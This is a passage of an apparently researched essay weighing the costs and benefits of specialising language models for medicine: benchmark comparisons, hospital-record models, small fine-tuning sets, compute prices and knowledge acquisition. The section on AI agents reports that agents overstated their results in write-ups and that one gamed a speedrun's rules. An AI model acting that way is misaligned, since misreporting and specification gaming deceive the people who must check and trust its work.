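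The ties are more convincing than the losses, because some of the losses came from how the models formatted their answers. The team marked an answer wrong if it seemed to pick more than one option, which penalised models that had become worse at following the expected format. When every model was forced to choose a single letter, the medical models lost only 14.7% of the three-shot comparisons and tied 74.1%, but still won only 11.2%. Further training on medical text apparently made little difference to what most of these models could answer.

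Jeong and colleagues suggest that the base models had already trained on the papers later used to specialise them. Almost all of the medical models used PubMed as their main source, and public collections of general training text often include it. For example, the Pile, one of the general collections in Bloomberg's corpus, contributed 24.5 billion tokens of biomedical articles and abstracts, so Bloomberg's finance model had about half as much biomedical text available to it as Meditron-70B did.

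### Why earlier papers had found gains

To see how others had reached a different answer, the team repeated the analysis with two common shortcuts. They chose the prompt to suit the medical model and used it for the general model too, and they counted any difference in score, however small, as a win or a loss. When the prompts included no worked examples, these shortcuts raised the medical models' win rate from 9.4% to 70.5%.

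*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the study, illustrates how much the prompt matters. With prompts chosen separately for each model, Clinical-Camel-70B won none of its three-shot comparisons with its base model on medical knowledge and lost 36.4%. When both models used the prompts that worked best for Clinical-Camel-70B, it won 54.5% and lost none. On one test, the two models' best prompt layouts differed mainly in that one put asterisks around the word "Question" and the other put hash marks in front of it.

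The extended version also lists nine publications that introduced the medical models. Three did not compare the model with its base model, and none tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

The reported gains are small, so sampling error matters. MedQA has 1,273 test questions. If two models each answer about 60% correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is almost 4 points. The margin is narrower if they tend to miss the same questions, as related models usually do. Xie and colleagues reported a 2.5-point gain on MedQA for Me-LLaMA 70B, which could therefore be partly luck.

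### After fine-tuning, and on clinical notes

Medical pretraining could still be worthwhile if it made later fine-tuning work better. Jeong and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning both models in each pair on each test's training questions. On medical knowledge, the medical models won 53.8% of the comparisons and tied the rest, with an average gain of 1.6 points. Hernández Cano and colleagues had reported a similar gain of 1.8 points for Meditron-70B, so that gain seems to have been real, if small. Medical models built on Llama 3 won less often than most of those built on Llama 2, which fits the idea that medical pretraining adds less to a better base model.

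The medical models did worse on clinical notes. With three worked examples in the prompt, the ten models tested won 26.7% of comparisons, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%. There were only 30 comparisons, because most of the notes were too long to fit three examples in the prompt. In two of the three remaining datasets, the only task was to say what an abbreviation meant. The fine-tuning result is stronger evidence because it covers all eight datasets, and 90.7% of those comparisons were ties. Training on journal articles doesn't seem to help much with doctors' hurried notes, which are full of shorthand and errors.

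*CareMedEval dataset* (2025), from another group, found much the same when it tested how well models could critically appraise biomedical articles with the full text in the prompt. Only one pair of specialised and general models differed significantly.

The studies by Jeong and colleagues used questions with fixed answers, and specialisation might help more with open-ended advice to patients. They also fine-tuned with added parameters instead of updating the whole model. They could not cover every medical model, and a newer one may have been trained better.

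### Medical models and current general models

General models have improved at answering medical questions by far more than medical pretraining ever improved one. Llama 2 70B scored 59.8% on MedQA after fine-tuning on its training questions. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, November 2026) reported 94.7% for two general models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus. Some of that score may come from memorisation, since the questions are public. The strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions from the answer options alone. But their accuracy held up on the rest, so memorisation probably accounts for little of the 35-point rise.

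Specialised models can still be very good for their size. The same study included Google's medical models, MedGemma 4B and 27B. Across four medical tests, the 27B model scored 84.7%, ahead of two general models with 400 and 675 billion parameters. The 4B model scored 78.1% and beat three of the five other small models. The study did not include the general Gemma models they were built from, so it can't show how much the medical training contributed.

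In a second experiment in the study, the models had to answer without seeing the options. Average accuracy across all fourteen models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two MedGemma models fell the most. Their training may have improved their performance on multiple-choice exams more than their ability to recall medical facts.

The best general models have a clearer lead on realistic cases. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) scored models' answers to 2,756 cases from online medical communities against points made by verified physicians. GPT-5.2 came first with 39.2%. Baichuan M3, a medical model, scored 25.6%, about level with the general open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and well above Gemini 3 Pro, at 18.3%. An OpenAI model marked the answers and may have favoured other OpenAI models.

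Comparisons of finished clinical and general tools have given conflicting results. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), practising US physicians who didn't know which system had produced each answer rated OpenEvidence, a clinical tool, above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 for accuracy, usefulness and sourcing. An earlier study had found general tools ahead of OpenEvidence on several measures. The earlier study took its questions from an organisation's ChatGPT system and the later one from OpenEvidence, so each type of tool did better on questions from its own users. A clinical product's advantage can also come from the sources it searches, and the ratings don't separate that from the training of its model.

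### Hospital records

*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the best counterexample, a family of models called Lang1 with between 100 million and 7 billion parameters. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, trained them from scratch on 80 billion tokens of its own patient records and 627 billion tokens of web text.

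The models were tested on five predictions that matter for running a hospital: whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days, whether they would die, how long they would stay, which other conditions they had, and whether their insurer would refuse to pay. The score was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above one who did not, which is 50% for random guessing.

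Without fine-tuning, both general and specialised models did poorly, scoring between 36.6% and 71.7%, on every task except predicting deaths. So training on the records was not enough by itself. After fine-tuning on known outcomes, the 1-billion-parameter Lang1 beat similarly fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by 3.64 to 6.75 points. It also worked on other clinical tasks and at another health system, so some of what it had learned applied beyond one hospital.

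The compute for this was modest. If the 1-billion-parameter model processed the whole mixture once, the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D gives

6 × (1 × 10^9) × (707 × 10^9) ≈ 4.2 × 10^21 FLOPs

This is about a fifth of Meditron-70B's total. At the utilisation and rental price used for the earlier estimates, it comes to roughly 2,900 H100-hours, or $5,700. The expensive part was the 80 billion tokens of text, which NYU Langone already had because its staff had written it while treating patients. Another developer could not buy the same collection at any ordinary price.

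*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared 12 models on three tasks using hospital notes. Smaller models trained on clinical text matched or beat much larger ones trained on general text.

### German medical text

A field can also be thinly covered because little of its text is in the language needed. In German medicine, privacy rules push hospitals towards models small enough to run on their own machines. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a specialised model with 7 billion parameters could compete there with a general one with 24 billion.

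The team built its corpus by filtering the German part of a public web crawl. A small classifier, trained on a language model's labels as in the Intern-S1 project, selected 7.3 million medical documents out of 428 million. Continued pretraining of Qwen2.5-7B ran on 64 A100 chips for 64 hours, or about 4,100 GPU-hours. This training weakened the model's ability to follow instructions, so the team merged its parameters with those of the original model to restore some of that ability.

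Adaptation raised the small model's average on four German medical tests from 59.1% to 65.3%. Mistral-Small-24B, a general model with 24 billion parameters, scored 71.9%, so adaptation closed about half the gap. When GPT-4.1-mini compared the two models' answers to medical questions, it chose the small model's answer 9% of the time before adaptation and 31% afterwards.

Doll and colleagues call the small model competitive, and it may be the best choice for a hospital that can't run anything larger. But it did worse than the larger model in most comparisons. The larger model is open-weight, so anyone with the hardware to run it could have downloaded it and got better answers without any training.

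Adapting the larger model helped even less. Its average score rose by 3.0 points, within the margin of error, and GPT-4.1-mini preferred the original model's answers. The team thinks its merging method may not suit larger models.

Much of the small model's gain also came from training on more German text. A control copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the same amount of randomly chosen German web text (less than 1% of it medical), improved by 2.6 points before merging, compared with 5.8 for the copy trained on medical text. On the German version of MedQA, the control copy did slightly better.

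### Where the data are private or scarce

One way to reconcile these results is that specialisation is worthwhile when the base model has not already trained on the text, because the text is private or scarce.

The evidence is stronger for training on private data. Models trained on published papers performed about as well as their base models on clinical notes, while models trained on hospital records beat much larger general models at tasks based on such records. The comparison is imperfect because Jeong and colleagues mostly tested reading and Jiang and colleagues tested prediction. A stricter experiment would train one copy of a base model on papers and another on the same amount of hospital text, then compare them on the same notes.

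BloombergGPT is a weak counterexample, because it is better evidence about the value of public financial text than about the value of Bloomberg's forty years of financial archives. Only 5 billion of its 363 billion financial tokens came from Bloomberg's own writers. About 298 billion came from a crawl of financial websites, much of which other developers could presumably collect too. The model also had little opportunity to benefit from its private data on the public tests that Li and colleagues used.

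The case for specialising on scarce data is weaker. Training on German medical text helped a small model, but almost half of the benefit came from ordinary German, and a larger general model was still better. Intern-S1's gains in chemistry and materials science suggest that specialising may help more in neglected sciences, although that project used trillions of tokens and a lot of other training. Text that is hard for the developer of a general model to find is also usually hard for a specialist to find.

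Private data would therefore give its owner an advantage that outsiders can't easily copy. A hospital can train a model on its own records, as NYU Langone did, but someone with rented chips and a downloaded model has only public text, and most of the medical evidence suggests that training on public text adds little to a strong base model.

This argument depends on the base model having already trained on the public text. If its developer filtered out a subject, published papers on that subject are new to the model, and the ties that Jeong and colleagues found are weak evidence of what further training on those papers would achieve.

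## The case that specialisation is becoming cheap

Most of the large reported costs of specialising a medical model date from 2023 and 2024, when developers usually began with tens of billions of tokens of journal text. The third view is that these costs are out of date. Developers now raise medical test scores by fine-tuning on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Each computing operation costs less than it did, AI agents can take over much of the engineering, and a developer who waits a few months can download a better general model.

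In medicine, the text and compute needed to specialise a model do seem to be becoming cheap. The case is much weaker for expert labour and evaluation, partly because the cheap methods rely on answers that experts have already written.

### Fine-tuning on a thousand examples

In *m1*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) started with 196,000 medical questions from public datasets, many of them from exams. They removed every question that either of two versions of Qwen2.5, a general open-weight model, could already answer, leaving 37,000. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger open-weight model, then wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the team kept the 23,000 it answered correctly. From these they selected 1,000 examples, balanced across medical specialties.

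Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on these 1,000 examples raised its average score on ten sets of medical questions from 60.7% to 68.2%. The three best medical models of about 70 billion parameters, trained on at least 40,000 examples, scored between 67.7% and 71.1%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from 51.3% to 57.8% with 1,000 examples and to 60.3% with all 23,000, so 1,000 examples were enough for more than two-thirds of the gain.

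An even smaller set of training examples may be enough. Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Medical Reasoning with Minimal Fine-Tuning Data*, scored examples by difficulty and by how strongly each would change the model, then kept those that scored high on both. They report that fine-tuning on 1% of a dataset, chosen this way, matches the results of fine-tuning on all of it. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 38.8% on nine medical tests before any fine-tuning.

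| Dataset | Examples | Trained on all | Trained on a random 1% | Trained on a selected 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huatuo | 19,704 | 43.4 | 39.4 | 42.8 |
| Huatuo-DS | 22,000 | 48.1 | 40.0 | 45.4 |
| FineMed | 17,000 | 38.6 | 38.8 | 41.5 |
| m1 | 23,493 | 54.0 | 49.2 | 51.0 |
| MedReason | 32,682 | 39.4 | 36.0 | 39.5 |
| UltraMedical | 409,593 | 46.5 | 45.4 | 46.4 |

The claim holds up well for UltraMedical and fairly well for Huatuo. On FineMed and MedReason, training on everything barely changed the score, so matching it is a low bar. On m1 and Huatuo-DS, the two datasets that helped most, the selected 1% fell about three points short. (The Huatuo-DS figure is also doubtful, because six of the nine scores behind it duplicate another row and don't produce the stated average.)

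The averages also hide some large differences. After training on the selected 1% of MedReason, the model scored 46.1% on MedQA, compared with 53.3% before fine-tuning and 61.5% after training on the full set. Its scores on other tests made up for this in the average, though one of those tests seems to have only about a hundred questions and is weighted the same as MedQA.

The random samples are perhaps better evidence than the selected ones that specialisation is becoming cheap. A random 1% of m1, about 235 examples, produced two-thirds of the gain from the full dataset.

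Other results are less favourable to small datasets. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B did better on MedQA after training on a selected 30% of a medical dataset than on all of it, but worse on two other tests. The paper suggests that full coverage may still matter for some kinds of knowledge. Ossowski, Zhang and colleagues trained OctoMed, a leading open medical model that also reads images, on more than 8 million worked answers. A few hundred examples can evidently produce a large improvement, but developers who want the best model of a given size still use far more.

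The main saving comes from skipping continued pretraining. Shrinking the fine-tuning set saves almost no compute, because fine-tuning already uses so little. Even if every m1 example ran to 4,000 tokens, one pass through all 23,000 would take an 8-billion-parameter model about three H100-hours, or $6. Selecting the best 1% can use as much compute as it saves, since Zhuang and colleagues had to work out the effect of every example in the five smaller datasets, which takes about as much compute as training on them once.

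### Where the answers come from

Expert labour also looks cheap in these projects. In *MedReason*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and a knowledge graph, a database of links between diseases, symptoms, drugs and the like, to write explanations of the answers to exam questions. GPT-4o picked out the medical terms in each question and its correct answer. A program found the shortest chains of links between those terms in the graph, and GPT-4o wrote an explanation that followed the most relevant chains. The team then had a model answer the question from the explanation alone and discarded the explanation if the answer was wrong. They kept 32,682 of about 45,000 explanations. GPT-4o fees for the whole job were about $3,600, or 11 cents for each explanation kept.

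Doctors from seven specialties compared a sample of the explanations with ones from an earlier dataset, and mostly preferred the new ones. They judged a little over 25 questions per specialty, so they probably saw less than 1% of the dataset. Preferring one explanation to another also doesn't establish that it is correct.

Wu and colleagues found that training on the full dataset raised Llama 3.1 8B's average from 45.8% to 51.2%. Zhuang and colleagues gained less than one point from the same data and base model. The two teams used somewhat different tests, and Zhuang and colleagues seem to have used LoRA instead of updating the whole model, which may explain part of the gap. A developer who bought this dataset for $3,600 could not be sure of a five-point gain.

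m1 and MedReason depend on questions with known answers. Examiners and researchers wrote these over many years, and other people built the graph. The developers got this work for free and could use it to check a model's reasoning automatically. In a field without exam papers or answer keys, someone qualified would have to write them or judge the reasoning directly. So these methods make expert labour cheaper in fields where experts have already published a lot of their work in a usable form.

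### The price of an operation

Several developers state what they assume an hour of chip time costs, which gives a rough idea of how prices have moved. One of the *FinGPT* papers used $2.30 for an A100-hour in 2023. In 2025, Ettinger and colleagues used $2 for an hour on an H100, which can do about three times as many operations. At the utilisation rates used for the earlier estimates, a run of 10^21 operations would have cost:

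A100, 2023: 10^21 ÷ (4.75 × 10^17) × $2.30 ≈ $4,800

H100, 2025: 10^21 ÷ (1.48 × 10^18) × $2 ≈ $1,350

The price fell by a factor of about 3.6 in roughly two years. Training Meditron-70B would have cost $98,000 at the 2023 price, compared with $27,000 on H100s.

Almost all of the fall comes from the newer chip. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2025) still assumed $2 for an A100-hour, only 13% below the *FinGPT* figure. These prices are three teams' working assumptions rather than a survey of the market, and rents could rise again if demand for chips outran supply.

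Continued pretraining of a small model now costs very little. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web pages. The run took 31 hours on eight H100s, or about 250 GPU-hours, which would cost $500 at $2 per GPU-hour. The group's earlier run on the same 7.3 million documents took about 4,100 A100-hours. The H100's greater speed explains only about a threefold difference, and the earlier run may have gone through the text several times or used its chips inefficiently. Hardware and software still matter, since an 8-billion-parameter model needed almost 2,000 GPU-hours for the same text on older AMD chips.

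With cheaper compute, developers can also afford more trial runs, which accounted for most of the computing behind Olmo 3. They can't always save money by keeping the trials small. Ostapenko and colleagues compared two sources of medical training text: web pages chosen by a filter, and pages rephrased by a language model. The rephrased text worked better in short runs and the filtered text in longer ones, so a developer who ran only a short trial would have chosen the wrong source for a long run.

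The other costs don't fall with the price of chips. Doll and colleagues used compute worth a few hundred dollars for each adapted model, but they couldn't find a few available doctors to evaluate the models, so they had GPT-5-mini compare the answers instead.

### AI agents as engineers

The published costs leave out engineering, which for Meditron-70B probably cost more than the chips. AI agents, models that can write and run programs and carry out long tasks on their own, might therefore reduce the total cost more than cheaper chips would.

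METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. It calls this the agent's time horizon. In March 2025, METR found that the horizon on mostly software tasks was about an hour and had been doubling roughly every seven months, and it has since grown well past an hour. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) writes that most of the people he meets at leading laboratories now code entirely through AI systems. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells such systems, but METR's figures are consistent with his account.

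Much of the work of specialising a model seems to suit AI agents. The Meditron team scraped and cleaned data and changed the training software. These were long software jobs, and a developer can usually tell whether a program works.

Recent models have been less successful at inventing better ways to train. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, asked them to find a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. The human method lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best agent achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time on experiments. Another model achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

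This is only modest evidence against the view that specialisation is becoming cheap, because the test covered one human method and a developer who follows a published medical recipe does not need to invent anything. The result matters more in a field without a recipe, where someone has to choose the text, notice that an approach has failed and think of another. METR (2026) had also warned in July that reports of AI's contributions to AI research are biased towards successes, so the failures that would matter most to a developer are probably underreported.

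An agent's overstated results are a bigger problem for users who lack the skill to do the work themselves. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, an agent tried to beat the record for training a small image classifier. It cut the time from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds, a real improvement, but it also exploited gaps in the rules, and people had to do a lot of regrading to find out how much of the gain was legitimate. A claim that a model now gives better medical advice is harder to check than a training time with a fixed accuracy target, and the agent's owner may need to hire a doctor. Agents can therefore reduce engineering costs while adding to the cost of evaluation.

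### Waiting for a better general model

The cheapest way to get a better medical model may be to use a general model without specialising it. Xie and colleagues used about 112,000 GPU-hours to train Me-LLaMA 70B, which scored 62.3% on MedQA after fine-tuning on the test's own training questions. In the m1 comparison, Qwen2.5-7B, a general model a tenth of that size, scored 61.5% with no medical fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-32B, which is less than half the size of Me-LLaMA 70B, scored 75.3%. Alibaba released both Qwen models in 2024, the same year as the Me-LLaMA paper. The teams tested their models differently, but the larger Qwen model's 13-point lead is too large for that to matter much.

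How long a developer would have to wait depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used Artificial Analysis benchmark scores to put the best open-weight model 3.4 months behind, down from a peak of nearly ten months around December 2024. Epoch AI found that the gap averaged four months between January and May 2026.

The gap is wider on tests whose questions are secret. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be the better guide for someone with an unusual task. The gap also varies by ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, puts it at about seven months for working out how to assemble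 IKEA furniture from photographs.

Even at ten months, waiting compares quite well with training. EPFL released Meditron-70B about four months after Meta released the model it was built on, and gained 2.5 points. But the best open-weight models are usually very large, and someone with a single consumer graphics card has to wait for a smaller one. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on such a card matched the best available performance within a year.

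A developer who waits for a newer general model spends nothing on text, compute or expert labour for training. The developer still has to test whether the new model can do the job, and a large model costs more to run than a small one. Waiting only works for abilities that general models will acquire anyway. This excludes tasks that depend on private hospital records, and probably any subject that the makers of general models filter out of their training text.

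A developer can also wait for a better base model and then specialise it. Training on the 1,000 m1 examples added more than seven points to a base model that was already much better at medicine than Llama 2.

### Why so few examples are enough

Sceptics of the claim that specialisation is becoming cheap reply that small datasets work because the base model already holds the knowledge. A thousand worked answers can't contain much of medicine. If training on them improves a model by seven points across ten sets of questions, the model is probably drawing on medicine it learned in pretraining, and the examples have taught it to reason through a question before answering.

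Huang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own models. Longer reasoning raised the models' scores up to about 4,000 tokens, with no further gain beyond that. In the failures the team examined, the models often lacked the medical facts they needed, and more reasoning sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Larger models and more training data helped where longer reasoning did not.

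The results for newer base models in *Towards Efficient Medical Reasoning with Minimal Fine-Tuning Data* also fit this explanation. Qwen3-8B averaged 53.1% after training on a random 1% of a medical dataset, 45.5% after a random 10% and 45.2% after a random half. Training on more examples lowered the score, which would be strange if the examples were supplying knowledge the model lacked. The data may have been worse than what the model could already produce.

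Some of the gain may have nothing to do with medicine. Ostapenko and colleagues trained a model on multiple-choice questions written from Wikipedia articles unrelated to medicine, and its scores on medical multiple-choice tests rose sharply. The improvement disappeared when they scored the model on the probability it assigned to the text of each answer, instead of asking it to pick a letter. In *Beyond Distillation* (2025), a model trained only on the easiest medical questions beat an established medical model on a much harder test. The paper concludes that current benchmarks may not capture real progress in reasoning.

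Doll and colleagues saw something similar during continued pretraining. GPT-5-mini's preference for the adapted models' answers reached 90% of its eventual gain after about 1.7 billion tokens, while scores on factual questions took about 3.5 billion to reach the same point. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. If it is real, a model can sound like a doctor well before it has learned the medicine, and a developer who stops training early to save money might not notice that the knowledge is missing.

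If the sceptics are right, the low prices apply only to subjects already covered in the base model's training data. Medicine is one of the best-covered subjects. Ostapenko and colleagues' filters rated 28% of one large collection of educational web pages as good medical material and only 10% as good mathematics. A developer whose subject was missing from the training data would have to supply the knowledge as well as the examples, and the thousand-example results give no estimate of that cost.

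## Whether further training adds knowledge or brings out what is there

Much of the disagreement about price comes from disagreement about whether further training adds knowledge. If it mostly brings out knowledge already in the base model, it should be cheap, but it can't take the model far beyond its base. If it has to add new knowledge, it needs far more text and compute, and the large bills for continued pretraining are easier to justify.

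Evidence since 2023 suggests that further training can both add knowledge and bring out what the model already has, but the costs differ greatly. If a developer only needs the model to have access to the right facts, letting it look them up is often cheaper than training.

### The thin-layer account of fine-tuning

The best-known case that further training can be cheap is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, Meta's predecessor to Llama 2, on 1,000 prompts with good answers. Most came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote 200 of the answers. Even with 15 passes through the set's roughly 750,000 tokens, the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D gives only 4.4 × 10^18 operations, about three H100-hours or $6.

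Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use. They called this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis.

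The experiment is good evidence that a thousand examples can shape a model's answers. It is weaker evidence about whether further training adds knowledge, because the crowd workers chose the answer they preferred, and the team didn't try to teach the model facts it lacked.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, examined the inner workings of very small models whose abilities they knew exactly. One model could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same number, so the model could get the right answer by adding that number to the old count. Fine-tuning often added a small step like this, which they called a wrapper, and left the original ability in place. Removing a few of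 the model's parameters could bring the old behaviour back.

Jain and colleagues warn that safety training, too, may be only a wrapper around abilities the model already has. But their result covers cases where pretraining had already supplied a relevant ability, so it doesn't show what happens when that ability is missing.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

A year later, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested that case directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked Google's PaLM 2-S model short factual questions, such as where a place is located, repeating each one many times with different examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, which happened with about 36% of the facts.

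The team then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They tested it on other questions, so the score measured how well it could still use what it had learned in pretraining. The score usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned everything in the training set, and it did worse on the test. A simple formula described the effect well:

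accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown facts the model has learned so far, each as a share of the training set. Learning unknown facts therefore lowered accuracy by about as much as learning known ones raised it. In the worst case, when the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy fell from a peak of 37.5% to 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions the original model had reliably answered, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

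Fine-tuning can evidently add facts, but in this experiment it added them slowly and made the model worse at using its existing knowledge. This may be because training makes new answers more likely even in unrelated contexts, as in earlier work that *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes. A developer can avoid most of the damage by stopping training early or removing the unknown facts from the training data, but then the model doesn't learn them.

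Base models have already partly learned many facts before further training begins. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model was trained to match medical terms with their code numbers. By the tenth pass through the training data, it had finished learning the terms it had partly learned beforehand, but it was still learning others in the twentieth. Which terms were partly learned beforehand depended on the model as well as the term, so the same training set could require less training for one base model than for another.

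### How often a fact has to appear

If fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts, the alternative is continued pretraining, and its cost depends on how often each fact must be repeated. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured the effect of repetition by training models from scratch on invented biographies, with details such as each person's birth date, university and employer. They generated the facts at random, so they could calculate how much information a model had stored. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times.

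At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold 14 billion bits, which by one estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Space is therefore probably not the main constraint for a specialist model. The repetition needed to learn new facts is more of a problem. Meditron's collection of clinical guidelines, for example, has 113 million tokens. If its facts were new to the model and each appeared there once, 1,000 exposures would take 113 billion tokens, more than twice Meditron's whole training set. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take about 32,000 H100-hours, or $64,000. With 100 exposures, it would cost $6,400.

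These are rough guides, because Allen-Zhu and Li were filling models to capacity, and a model with room to spare may learn a fact sooner. Other text in the mix can increase the number of exposures needed. When only one token in eight was useful and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored about 20 times less of the useful knowledge. With 1,000 exposures, they stored only 1.3 times less. Putting a marker at the start of every useful passage cut the twentyfold loss to twofold.

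The repetitions can vary in wording and format. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, collected 36 documents published after their base models' training data ended: computer science papers, US court opinions and medical case reports. They trained the models on the original documents, on paraphrases, or on blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages that a language model had written about them. Every version used the same number of tokens.

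In a run designed to resemble ordinary pretraining, a 7-billion-parameter model initially scored 34.3% on multiple-choice questions about facts in the documents. It scored 37.2% after repeated training on the original documents and 42.3% after training on the explanations alone. On questions that required combining facts, its score rose from 41.3% to 42.1% with the originals and 50.9% with the explanations. The explanations contained the tested phrases less often than the originals did, so the larger gains weren't simply due to seeing the answers more often. Explanations written by a weaker model worked about as well as those by a stronger one, which keeps their price down.

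Even after the best of these treatments, the model got more than half of the factual questions wrong. Lee and colleagues also cite an earlier project in which a 70-billion-parameter model, trained on elaborately rewritten documents, could recall 62.7% of the facts in them. They say it is difficult to teach a specific set of new facts by continued pretraining, and developers disagree on whether to try. Intern-S1's team did continued pretraining on 5 trillion tokens, while Google did none on text for MedGemma.

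The effect of further training may also depend on the base model. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) describes training six models further on newer web text. Five improved on questions about events after their original training data ended, but the Llama models, which had the most pretraining, gained less than OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 3 1B. The models also differed in other ways, so this is only a correlation. If the pattern holds, the strong general models that make the best bases are also the hardest to teach new knowledge through further training.

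### Facts a model holds but can't recall

How much this matters depends on how often a model lacks a fact rather than failing to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the text leading up to the fact and had it fill in the rest. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four differently worded questions, two of them in the reverse direction, and required correct answers to all four.

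GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25 to 33% of them without reasoning before they answered. Letting models reason first recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. This fits the sceptics' explanation of why a thousand worked medical answers can help so much.

Wikipedia is the most favourable source for such a test, because developers almost certainly train on it. Facts from an obscure journal, or from a subject the developer filtered out, are less likely to be in the model.

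### Eight models trained on German medicine

Most of these experiments isolate one kind of change, but Doll and colleagues tracked two kinds in the same training runs. They trained eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, for one pass over their 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web pages. They saved 18 copies of each model during training and merged each copy with the original model, as in their earlier project.

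They tested the copies on multiple-choice medical questions in German, as a measure of factual knowledge. They also gave them 216 open-ended medical prompts, and GPT-5-mini compared the answers with the original model's. To compare how quickly the two kinds of score rose, they fitted each with a curve that climbs steeply and then levels off:

y(x) = y₀ + (A − y₀) × (1 − e^(−x/τ))

Here x is the number of training tokens so far, y₀ is the starting score, A is the level the score approaches, and τ is a constant that is larger when the score rises more slowly. The score reaches 90% of its total gain when e^(−x/τ) falls to 0.1, at x = τ × ln 10, or about 2.3τ.

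The 1.7 billion tokens given earlier for preference and the 3.5 billion for factual accuracy are the medians of these points across the models. The change in how often the models used each word or word fragment, which can be measured without a judge, took 1.9 billion. In the Qwen2.5 models, GPT-5-mini's ratings of the answers for clarity, helpfulness and engagement rose early and levelled off, while its ratings for factual accuracy kept improving to the end. This supports the group's warning that a model can sound expert before it knows more.

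The difference in timing is not well established. Only six of the models produced usable curves for both scores, and preference rose faster in five of them. A pattern at least this strong would appear about 6% of the time if there were no real difference (p = 0.06). The 95% interval for the median gap includes zero, running from −0.3 to 3.9 billion tokens. But the word-use measure settled at about the same point as the preference scores, which makes an early change in style more believable.

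It is also unclear how much of the slower gain was new medical knowledge. In the group's earlier experiment, a model trained on random German web pages improved almost half as much as one trained on medical pages. The Qwen models had probably learned a good deal of medicine in English, so some of the improvement may come from using that knowledge more easily in German. The newer study has no random-text control to separate this effect from new knowledge.

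Larger models needed much more compute for each point of improvement in preference, where a point is one percentage point above an even score against the original model. The smallest Qwen2.5 model gained 63 points per 10^20 training operations, and the largest gained 5. Their runs took 29 and 251 GPU-hours, which at $2 an hour is about $5 per point for the smallest model and $25 for the largest. Among the Qwen3 models, the gain per 10^20 operations fell from 46 points to 4 as size increased to 4 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter model ended slightly below where it started. The gain in factual accuracy per operation also fell with size in Qwen3, but in Qwen2.5 it stopped falling beyond 1.5 billion parameters.

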